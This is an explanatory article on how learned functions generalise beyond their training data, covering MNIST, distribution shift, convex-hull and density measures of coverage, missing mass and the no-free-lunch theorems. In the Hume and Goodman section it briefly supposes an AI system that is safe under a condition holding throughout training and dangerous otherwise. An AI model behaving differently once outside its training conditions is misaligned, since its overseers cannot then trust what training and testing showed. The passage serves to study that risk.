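# Generalisation from finite random samples: how learned functions behave on inputs they were never trained on

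## The problem of learning a function from examples

In machine learning and statistics, generalisation is the performance of a learned function on inputs that were not among the examples it was learned from. In supervised learning, the usual setting, people collect a finite list of inputs with the correct output for each, and an algorithm turns the list into a function. The function gives an output for any possible input, including the vast majority that are not on the list. Spam filters are made this way, as are language models, which take text as input and predict the next word.

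Naming the digit in a handwritten image is the field's standard small example. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines that could read its forms, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwriting (Wagstaff, 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*). A selection from that collection, MNIST, has been a benchmark since 1994. It holds 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels.

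### Images, labels and the unknown rule

The input space is the set of all inputs the function could be given. If every pixel is either black or white, as in NIST's original scans, then the input space for images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels contains $2^{784}$ images, about $10^{236}$. The 60,000 training images are at most one in $10^{231}$ of them. MNIST itself has shades of grey, so its input space is even larger.

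The target function is the true rule that assigns an output to each input, here a digit from 0 to 9 to each image. We learn it from examples because nobody can write it down. The idea that such a rule exists is a slight idealisation, since most of the $10^{236}$ images look like static and show no digit, and some real handwriting is ambiguous. Wagstaff prints a digit that could pass for a 9 but that its writer meant as a 5. Where the same image can have different labels, theorists replace the target function with a probability for each label given the image. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this stochastic labelling and treat a fixed rule as the special case in which one label has probability 1.

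The training sample is the finite list of input-output pairs given to the algorithm, $S = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n))$, with $n = 60{,}000$ for the digits. The algorithm returns one function $h$ from a hypothesis class, the set of functions it is able to return. In a very simple class for the digits, each function computes ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels, one per digit, and outputs the digit with the largest sum. Each choice of the 7,850 adjustable numbers (784 weights and one constant for each of the ten digits) gives one function in the class. Richer classes have greater capacity, which is roughly the variety of labellings they can fit, and capacity affects what a random sample can guarantee.

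### Training error and risk

To score a function one needs a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how bad an answer is. For classification the natural choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical outputs it is often the squared difference. The training error is the average loss over the sample:

$$\hat{R}_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

A classifier that gets 600 of the 60,000 training digits wrong has a training error of 1%. Anyone with the data can compute this figure, but nobody needs a machine to label digits that already have labels. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss on a fresh example:

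$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, the probability distribution that produces the training examples. With the right-or-wrong loss, the risk is the probability that $h$ mislabels the next image. Because the risk weights each image by how likely it is to turn up, a classifier can give absurd answers on nearly all of the $10^{236}$ images and still have a risk close to zero, provided those images are static that no one ever scans. The support of a distribution is the region where it puts probability, which for a finite set of images means every image with a probability above zero. For continuous inputs, Chen and Xia give the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

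The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error, $R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)$. It can be large. For example, a lookup table could store the 60,000 training images with their labels and answer "0" for every other image. Its training error would be zero, but it would be wrong on about 90% of new digits, because only about a tenth of them are zeros.

Most of the theory that connects the two quantities assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The digits satisfy it only roughly. By Wagstaff's count, 539 people wrote the training images, about 111 each, and two sevens by the same person resemble each other more than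 two by different people. MNIST's creators kept the writers of the test images separate, so a good test score cannot come from recognising a writer's handwriting from training.

Since $P$ is unknown, nobody can compute the risk exactly. The usual substitute is the error on a test set that was not used in the fitting. With 10,000 test images and an error near 1%, chance can move the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points either way. The best published accuracy on the MNIST test set is 99.87%, or 13 mistakes. But hundreds of papers have reported results on those same 10,000 images, and repeated use could have tuned the methods to them. Yadav and Bottou (2019) tested this in *Cold Case* by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the original team had set aside and lost. A network with an error of 0.82% on the familiar test images had an error of 1.08% on the recovered ones. The difference is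 small, near the edge of sampling error, and the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from many small calculations of the same kind. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines the basic unit, a neuron, as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. A popular choice is ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max\{t, 0\}$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinearity, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. For digits, the network takes 784 pixels as input and produces ten scores, the highest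 of which gives the answer. Of the networks with one hidden layer that Yadav and Bottou trained, the one with 700 hidden neurons did best on the standard test. Such a network has 556,510 weights and biases, over nine times the number of training images.

Fitting the network means choosing those numbers. Gradient descent starts from random values and repeats one step many times. It computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

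$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w \hat{R}_S(h_w)$$

where $h_w$ is the network with weights $w$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples rather than all 60,000, which gives stochastic gradient descent. The loss in this formula cannot be the plain count of mistakes, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answer at all and the slope is then zero. Training therefore minimises a smoother loss, one that also falls as the right answer's score improves. There is in general no guarantee that the procedure reaches the lowest possible loss, since the loss of a deep network can have many separate valleys.

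Each update uses only the training images, but it also changes the network's output on a vast number of other images, because every input passes through the same weights. When a network learns to label one person's sevens, its answers on other people's sevens change, as do its answers on images of static. In a lookup table, correcting the entry for one image leaves every other answer unchanged.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

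"Interpolation" has two meanings in the literature. The older one is prediction at a point that lies between observations. Kolmogorov and Wiener, working on time series in the 1940s, used "interpolation" for estimating a missing value between recorded moments and "extrapolation" for predicting future values. With hundreds of dimensions, "between" needs a definition. A common one is that a point lies between the training inputs if it is inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

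In the newer meaning, a function interpolates when it reproduces every training output exactly, so that its training error is zero. Belkin (2021) uses the word this way in *Fit without fear*, even for data with wrong labels. "Exact fit" is a less confusing name. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) warn against confusing the two senses. A function can meet either definition without meeting the other. A straight line through a cloud of noisy points gives predictions between the points without passing through any of them. A lookup table fits its sample exactly but gives no useful predictions for other inputs.

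The convex hull is an awkward test even for the older meaning. Black-and-white images are corners of a 784-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies inside the convex hull of other corners. Every new black-and-white digit, even an ordinary 3, is therefore outside the hull of the training images. For real greyscale images, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull becomes negligible as one includes more pixels, well before one includes them all. The result also depends on the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test images do lie inside the hull if one measures in the last hidden layer of a trained network instead of in pixels.

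Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the support avoids this difficulty, because the support depends on which inputs the training distribution can produce. An ordinary handwritten 3 by a new writer is outside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space but still inside the support. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, where they describe all of the classical theory, which assumes the same distribution for training and testing, as a theory of interpolation in the everyday sense.

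### Three kinds of new input

A trained digit classifier may be given new images from the training distribution, from a shifted distribution, or from outside the training distribution's support. In all three cases its answers depend on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another that fits the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) treat this dependence as unavoidable in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The three cases otherwise differ a good deal, and evidence about one is often a poor guide to the others.

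When fresh images come from the training distribution, the question is how large the risk $R_P(h)$ is. Yadav and Bottou found exactly three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection, so a test score measures performance on images that are almost never in the training sample. The same process produced the training and test sets, which makes both the training error and the test error informative about future errors.

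Deployment inputs follow a distribution $Q$, which may differ from the training distribution $P$. The relevant risk is then $R_Q(h)$, the same average weighted by $Q$. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of digits written by Census staff and 5% of digits written by teenagers. If staff write 90% of the digits under $P$ and teenagers write 90% under $Q$, the same function has a risk of 1.4% under $P$ and 4.6% under $Q$. NIST's original training digits came from Census employees and its test digits from high-school students, and an evaluation of 46 classifiers found the students' digits significantly harder to classify. The digits had also been cut out of the two groups' forms by different methods, so handwriting was not the only difference. MNIST was created to make the training and test sets alike by mixing the two groups.

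A shift can also make the task easier. Wagstaff assembled test digits into valid US ZIP codes, in which 8s and 9s are rare, and applied a standard classifier with an error rate of 2.07% on single digits. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 9.9% of five-digit codes would contain a mistake, but the measured figure was 7.0%. Wagstaff attributes the difference at least partly to the different mix of digits. Mistakes clustered in the codes of a few untidy writers would also lower the figure.

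In these examples the inputs change but the rule stays the same, which is called covariate shift. The rule can also change. Some Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American clerk would read as a 7, so the same pixels may need different labels in two countries, and no function of the pixels alone can then be right in both. Chen and Xia call this concept shift, while the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and output.

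Outside the support, the training distribution gives no information about the correct output. Wagstaff mentions a dataset of the letters A to J in the same format as the digits. A digit classifier will assign a digit to each letter because it always picks the highest of its ten scores, but the training sample doesn't determine which digit that will be. In other cases, there is a correct answer and the function misses it. Yang and colleagues describe a model that fits five-digit addition perfectly but fails on six-digit numbers, even though the rules of arithmetic are the same.

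More data of the same kind does not close this gap. Continued sampling will eventually produce any image inside the support, though it could take extremely long, but it will never produce one outside. Yang and colleagues describe the support as the region "from which labels can ever be observed". Chen and Xia make the same point in terms of probability. The training distribution fixes the probability of each label only where it puts inputs, so any values elsewhere are consistent with it. The boundary is mathematically sharp but hard to locate in practice, because we cannot tell from a finite sample whether an input has probability zero or is just very rare.

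## How much of the input space a sample leaves empty

The 60,000 MNIST training images are an extremely small fraction of all possible images of their size, but that total counts images of static equally with handwritten digits. Other ways to measure what a sample leaves empty include how far a new input is from the training inputs, whether it lies between them, and how likely an input is to be new at all. These measures can give very different results for the same data, and some of them have little to do with whether a learned function gets the new input right.

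### Cells and distances

Suppose we divide the range of each coordinate into ten intervals. One coordinate gives 10 cells, two give 100, and $d$ give $10^d$. A sample of 60,000 points could reach at most 60% of the cells in five dimensions, 6% in six, and 0.0006% in ten. In 100 dimensions, a million points could reach at most one cell in every $10^{94}$. This exponential growth in the number of cells is the best-known form of the "curse of dimensionality".

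Real data do not spread evenly over the cells, which changes the figures. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, give an example using normally distributed variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one variable, about 30% of the data lie within one standard deviation of 1.5. With two independent variables, only about 5% lie within that distance of the point (1.5, 1.5), with three about 1%, and with four almost none. But if two variables are perfectly correlated, the share falls only from 30% to 20%, because the second adds no new direction for the data to vary in.

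Distances between points show the same problem. If $N$ points are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube inside it can expect to hold one point when its side $s$ satisfies

$$N s^d = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = N^{-1/d}$$

For a million points, $s$ is 0.001 in 2 dimensions, 0.25 in 10 and 0.87 in 100. In 100 dimensions, a neighbourhood with one training point in it therefore spans 87% of the range of every coordinate. Halving $s$ takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much in 10 dimensions and $10^{30}$ times as much in 100.

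In high dimensions, the nearest sample point is also not much closer than an average one. Two random points in the unit square are 0.52 apart on average, while the nearest of a million random points is typically about 0.0005 away. In the 100-dimensional unit cube, the average distance is about 4.1, and the nearest of a million points is still about 3 away.

Photographs are less scattered than this. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured distances in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The average distance between two training images is 4,838 and the closest pair are 701 apart, about a seventh of that. If the 3,072 numbers were independent and uniformly random, even the closest pair would be more than 90% as far apart as the average pair. (A single near-duplicate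 would be enough to produce the figure of 701, so it says little about the typical image.)

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other, and many researchers think that natural images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A million points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional surface are about as close to their neighbours, relative to the surface's size, as a million points in a ten-dimensional cube, however many pixels each image has. The intrinsic dimension therefore governs nearest-neighbour distances and the error rates that result from sparse data.

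### The convex hull in high dimensions

A new input $x$ is inside the convex hull of the training sample if it is a weighted average of the training inputs, with weights $\lambda_i$ such that

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1$$

If a point lies in the convex hull of the sample, the weights that express it as an average of the sample points also work for any subset of the coordinates. Measuring more coordinates can therefore move a point from inside the hull to outside it, but never the reverse.

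Balestriero and colleagues ran simulations, with 500,000 trials per setting, to estimate how often a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points when all points come from the same normal distribution. In two dimensions, ten training points enclose the new point about half the time. Reaching the same rate in seven dimensions takes about 250 training points, and the required number grows exponentially with the dimension.

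For higher dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that no point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ is slightly below $2^{d/2}$, and to 0 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}$ by a factor slightly larger than $d^{3/4}$. For $d = 100$, $2^{d/2}$ is about $10^{15}$. Balestriero and colleagues give the threshold as $2^{d/2}/d$, or about $10^{13}$ points for the same $d$, and add that with more points a new one will almost surely fall inside the hull. The theorem does not imply this last claim. Above the threshold, at least one of the $N$ points probably lies in the hull of the others, but among $10^{15}$ points this can happen even if each has only a tiny chance of it.

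Enclosing a typical new point takes far more data. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the hull of uniform points fills the ball only when $N$ reaches about $d^{(d+1)/2}$, which is $10^{101}$ for $d = 100$. For normally distributed points the threshold is about $e^{d/2}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$. Both results are limits as $d$ grows, so the figures for 100 dimensions are rough, but they support the argument of Balestriero and colleagues more strongly than the theorem does as they quoted it.

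The threshold also depends on the shape of the distribution. Bonnet and colleagues cite an older result that the hull of about $(2/\sqrt{e})^d$ random corners of a cube, or some 240 million for $d = 100$, fills nearly all of the cube's volume. But any corner not in the sample is still outside the hull, as with the black-and-white digits.

A low intrinsic dimension avoids the problem for distances, but it does not always reduce the number of training points needed to enclose a new one. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points on a winding curve, where a single number gives each point's position. The number of training points needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the space containing the curve, much as before. When they instead confined normally distributed data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding surrounding dimensions did not change the number needed.

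This is because a hull consists of averages of the training points, and averages of points on a curve generally fall off the curve. On a circle, for example, one number, the angle, locates each point, and a thousand training points may leave only tiny gaps. A new point on the circle still lies outside their hull, because any average of other points on the circle falls strictly inside it. Averages of points in a flat space stay in that space, so the dimension that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. This is two for a circle, and the full number of coordinates for a curve that winds in every direction.

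Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern as the curve in images. They reduced the number of dimensions either by keeping only a central patch of each image or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. With both methods, almost no test images were inside the hull by 147 dimensions, which is 19% of MNIST's pixels and 5% of CIFAR's. They then replaced the pixels with embeddings, lists of 512 numbers computed from each image, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. Some embeddings were random weighted sums of the pixels. Others came from inside ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, either with random weights or after training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull for 10, 20 and 30 numbers, in that order.

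| Images | Random weighted sums | Untrained ResNet18 | Trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

Training the network raised the share of test images inside the hull for MNIST, though with a large spread between selections (14 ± 12 at 30 numbers). It made little difference for the other two collections. Using all 512 numbers could only lower the shares.

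### Missing mass

Missing mass needs no geometry. It is the probability that the next input is one the sample does not contain:

$$M = \Pr[X \notin \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}]$$

Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, call the remaining probability, $1 - M$, the sample coverage, and use it to bound the error on unseen inputs. Nobody can compute $M$ directly without knowing the distribution, but there is a simple estimate named after Irving J. Good and Alan Turing. If $N_1$ is the number of values that occur exactly once among $n$ draws, then

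$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 300 values appear exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimated chance that the next draw is a new value is 300/1,000, or 30%. The estimate comes from setting aside each draw in turn and checking whether its value appears among the other 999. The value is missing exactly when it was seen only once, which is true for 300 of the 1,000 draws.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each of these checks uses a sample of $n-1$ draws instead of $n$. If value $x$ has probability $p_x$, the two expectations are

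$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{M}] = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n$$

and they differ by at most $1/n$, here 0.001. The i.i.d. assumption does real work here. If the 1,000 draws were consecutive words from a cookery book, the estimate would say little about the next word in a legal contract.

Roos and colleagues counted repeated inputs in 17 standard datasets. Adult, a table of 32,562 records, has 25 repetitions, so at least 99.8% of its records occur only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, nearly every new record will be missing from the sample. A set of 699 breast cancer records is at the other extreme, with 236 repetitions, so its estimate must lie between 0.32 and 0.66. The handwritten digits almost never repeat exactly, and their estimate is practically 1. If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, $M$ is exactly 1 for every finite sample, because no value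 ever comes up twice.

Missing mass is informative for words or coarse table entries, which recur often. For images, it shows only that memorising the sample would be useless, because any image not in the sample counts as missing, whether it is a handwritten 7 that differs from a training image in one pixel or a photograph of a giraffe.

### Is high-dimensional learning always extrapolation?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude from their hull experiments that learning in high dimension always amounts to extrapolation, a claim they put in their title. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) repeats that most high-dimensional test points lie outside the hull, which in effect makes generalisation an extrapolation problem.

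The claim is nearly right as geometry. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training images. This was also true when each image was represented by the 64 numbers that a trained ResNet computes just before its output.

The test images were not far outside the hull, however. The CIFAR-10 test image farthest from the hull is about 3,500 away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values in all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude, and with random images they were larger still. Real test images are much closer to the hull because they resemble the training images. In one example, the nearest point on the hull was a blend of 26 training photographs. Moving an image onto the hull visibly changes the object in it, so Yousefzadeh does not regard the remaining distance as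 noise, and describes the task as moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set. Classifying tumours with a network trained on shoes would be outside that scope.

The distinction between points inside and outside the convex hull of the training data leaves out most of what people usually mean by "extrapolation". It also cannot explain why the best MNIST classifier mislabels 13 test images, since the 9,987 that the classifier labels correctly are outside the hull too.

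Balestriero and colleagues argue for this consequence themselves. They oppose using hull membership to predict performance and call for a better geometrical definition of extrapolation. Their title is easy to misread as saying that networks do well on inputs unlike their training data, which experiments on ordinary test images cannot establish. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie, and that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond that surface.

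### Which measure goes with error

Some evidence suggests that the convex hull of the training data matters. Barbiero and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets, mostly far smaller than image collections, and scored test points inside and outside the hull separately. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

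| Classifier | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three did worse outside the hull. But points outside the hull also tend to be farther from any training point, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of being outside. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model could do better just outside the hull, close to training points, than in a sparse region inside it.

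Bonnasse-Gahot separated the effects of hull membership and distance to the nearest training image. The networks had 128 neurons in their last hidden layer, and a second network, an autoencoder, compressed the activity of those neurons into fewer numbers and reconstructed it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all test images fell inside the hull in this compressed space, which is compatible with Yousefzadeh's result because compression can flatten a curved surface that looks high-dimensional in the original coordinates. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside, which left plenty in each group to compare. Bonnasse-Gahot then used hull membership and distance to predict whether the network would classify each image correctly. Distance was the stronger predictor, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. The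 effect of hull membership was unreliable across networks and datasets. Distance also failed as a predictor in some tests of one weak network on CIFAR-10, but otherwise the pattern held for both digits and photographs.

A similar result comes from chemistry, where researchers use learned models in place of slow quantum calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) described the surroundings of each atom by a long list of numbers and kept the directions in which the data varied most. All the test points were inside the hull when they kept two directions, but almost none were when they kept the 10 to 20 that the models needed to reach their best accuracy. For several of the elements they studied, the few test points that stayed inside were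 exact copies of training points.

Zeni and colleagues proposed to measure instead how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of a test point. Their estimate is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{k-1}{N\,V}$$

where $N$ is the number of training points and $V$ the volume of a ball around $x$ that reaches its $k$ nearest training points. They computed the volume with the intrinsic dimension of the data, not the number of raw coordinates. Errors in the predicted forces rose as this density fell, in crystals of six elements and in small clusters of gold atoms, although the exact relation differed between systems and depended on how the atoms were described.

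Measuring density also avoids the mistakes that a hull test makes on curved data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the hull of points on a circle includes the empty middle, where there are no data. The hull also excludes new points on the circle, however close they are to the training points. In high dimensions this second mistake becomes the main one, and the review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that a hull test then classes most points as out of distribution.

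The amount of training data near the new input therefore has the best support of any kind of coverage as a guide to performance, but much depends on how distance is measured. Yousefzadeh notes that moving a cat to the other side of a picture or changing the background puts the image far from the original in raw pixels without changing its label. Distances inside a trained network can stay small despite such changes, which may be why they work better, but they are available only after the network has been trained.

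*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) treats two inputs as close if small changes to the network's weights affect its outputs on both in similar ways. The paper tests a network trained on handwritten MNIST digits on printed ones. The network did fairly well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 but poorly on 6, 7 and 9, and its accuracy was higher where the printed digits were closer to the training data by this measure.

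A network can misclassify an input even when a training example is very close to it. For almost any image that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can find another that a person can't tell apart from the first but that the network gets wrong. Ordinary sampling rarely turns up such images, so the averages that link distance to error barely reflect them.

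## Why the data alone do not settle unseen values

The training sample is consistent with any label for a new image, even one that differs from a training image in a single pixel. A learner that gives both images the same label assumes that the target function rarely changes between neighbouring inputs. A simple counting argument proves that every prediction at an unseen input needs some assumption about the target function.

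### An even split at every unseen input

Suppose the input space contains $N$ inputs and there are $k$ possible outputs. A function is then a table with $N$ entries, each of which can take $k$ values, so there are $k^N$ functions. A sample with $n$ different inputs fixes $n$ entries and leaves the others free, so $k^{N-n}$ functions fit it exactly. Now choose an unseen input $x'$ and an output $y'$. The fitting functions with $f(x') = y'$ have one more fixed entry, and their number is

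$$k^{N-n-1}$$

The number of fitting functions that output $y'$ at $x'$ is the same for every $y'$, so each of the $k$ possible outputs accounts for exactly $1/k$ of them.

A tenth of all the functions that fit the 60,000 MNIST training images label a new, clear 7 as a 7, and another tenth label it as a 0. Adding the correct label for one more image rules out nine-tenths of the fitting functions, but the rest still split evenly among the ten digits on every other unseen image.

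Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of a bowl of oatmeal that is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds knows which of those are tasty, but four functions still fit that data, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds as tasty or not. Whatever a learner predicts for those two kinds, it is right about both under one of the four functions, about one under two of them, and about neither under the last.

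A small hypothesis class narrows the choice, but someone has to pick the class. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$ and must predict $f(0)$. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has $19^{15}$ of them. Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which gives $f(0) = 0$. But another function also fits:

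$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

Here "mod 19" means taking the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ there, but $f_2(0) = 9$.

The obvious complaint is that $f_2$ comes from too large a class. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic. Nineteen of them fit the observations, one for each possible value of $f(0)$, so the even split persists inside the class. The straight lines, by contrast, form a class of only 361 functions, and $f_1$ is the only one that fits:

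$$\mathcal{H}_1 = \{a_1x + a_0\}, \qquad \mathcal{H}_2 = \{x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0\}$$

But $\mathcal{H}_2$, which consists of the straight lines with $x^3 - 4x^2$ added to each, also has 361 members, and only $f_2$ fits. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that shifts of this kind leave the standard measures of capacity unchanged, so those measures give no reason to prefer 0 over 9.

$\mathcal{H}_2$ seems like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it after choosing the data. But if someone had proposed it beforehand, it would have had the same formal standing as $\mathcal{H}_1$. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule in general either. Rounding a number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

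### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a result about learning algorithms. The result concerns the off-training-set error, which is the expected error on inputs that the sample does not contain. Suppose there are two labels, and write $A(S)$ for the function that algorithm $A$ returns from sample $S$. In its simplest form, the theorem is that for every algorithm and every distribution of inputs,

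$$\frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[R^{\text{off}}_f(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

where the sum runs over all $2^N$ target functions. On average over targets, no algorithm beats a coin toss on unseen inputs.

The proof fixes the sampled inputs and groups together all the targets that give them the same labels. Every target in a group produces the same sample, so the algorithm returns the same function $h$ for all of them. At any unseen input, half of the group agrees with $h$ and half does not, so the average error over the group is 1/2. This step depends on the uniform average, because half of the targets carry half of the weight only if every target counts equally. If targets that change rarely between neighbouring inputs had more weight, an algorithm that favours them would do better than 1/2. Wolpert's original version also allows random labels, with the probability of label 1 at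 each input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation holds back part of the training sample, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and picks the candidate with the lowest error on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the candidate with the highest error. For a fixed list of candidates, each procedure is a rule that turns a sample into a function, so both have the same average error on unseen inputs. In Wolpert's phrase, there are "as many" targets for which anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as the reverse, if each target is weighted by the size of the win.

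Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is difficult to produce targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation. Wolpert argues that this preference for cross-validation implies a belief about which targets are likely, and that nobody has managed to write that belief down. Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to expose such beliefs, and explicitly does not recommend it as a description of the world.

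The exact tie also depends on scoring each prediction as either right or wrong. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that squared error does distinguish between algorithms. If the labels are 0 and 1 and both are equally likely, a prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a prediction of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5. Squared error therefore favours the cautious prediction, but it gives no reason to think that one label is more likely than the other.

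David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not logically imply future ones, and that defending induction by its past success is circular. Nelson Goodman added that "the pattern will continue" is not a prediction until we say which pattern. Call an object "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald not examined before that date is grue only if it is blue. Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar example for AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe under some condition that holds throughout training and dangerous otherwise, so training an AI system on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones.

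### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that the past success of simple rules does not justify choosing $f_1$. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems, each with its own target function, and has seen the complete solutions to the first few. We can treat the position in the series as the input and the whole target function as the output. This larger problem has $k^N$ possible outputs, and the earlier argument applies without change, so the possible continuations of the series split evenly over every possible next function. A learner that had seen a thousand problems on the 19 numbers and found a straight line each time would still have $19^{19}$ candidates for the next function, about $2 \times 10^{24}$, all equally common among the continuations.

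The same argument applies to evolution. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature computes one fixed function on the 19 numbers and survives the day only if its output equals that day's input. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors' functions all fit the three observations. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the survivors lives through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if the population began with a surplus of functions like $f_1$, perhaps because simple chemical processes produce them more often.

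A learner that already expects new problems to resemble old ones can still benefit from experience. The result shows that this expectation cannot ultimately come from experience.

### Is the uniform average a fair test?

Weighting all targets equally assumes that nothing can be learned. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under the uniform distribution, the next element is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the equivalence of all algorithms uninteresting because it applies to a universe in which every algorithm is bound to fail.

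Wolpert had anticipated the complaint and replied that the uniform distribution is also the average over all possible distributions of targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same question then arises about those distributions, since one can ask why they should all count equally. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform weights, rather than everyone else having to justify different ones. They seem right, because an argument that is supposed to make no assumptions about targets cannot depend on a particular weighting of them.

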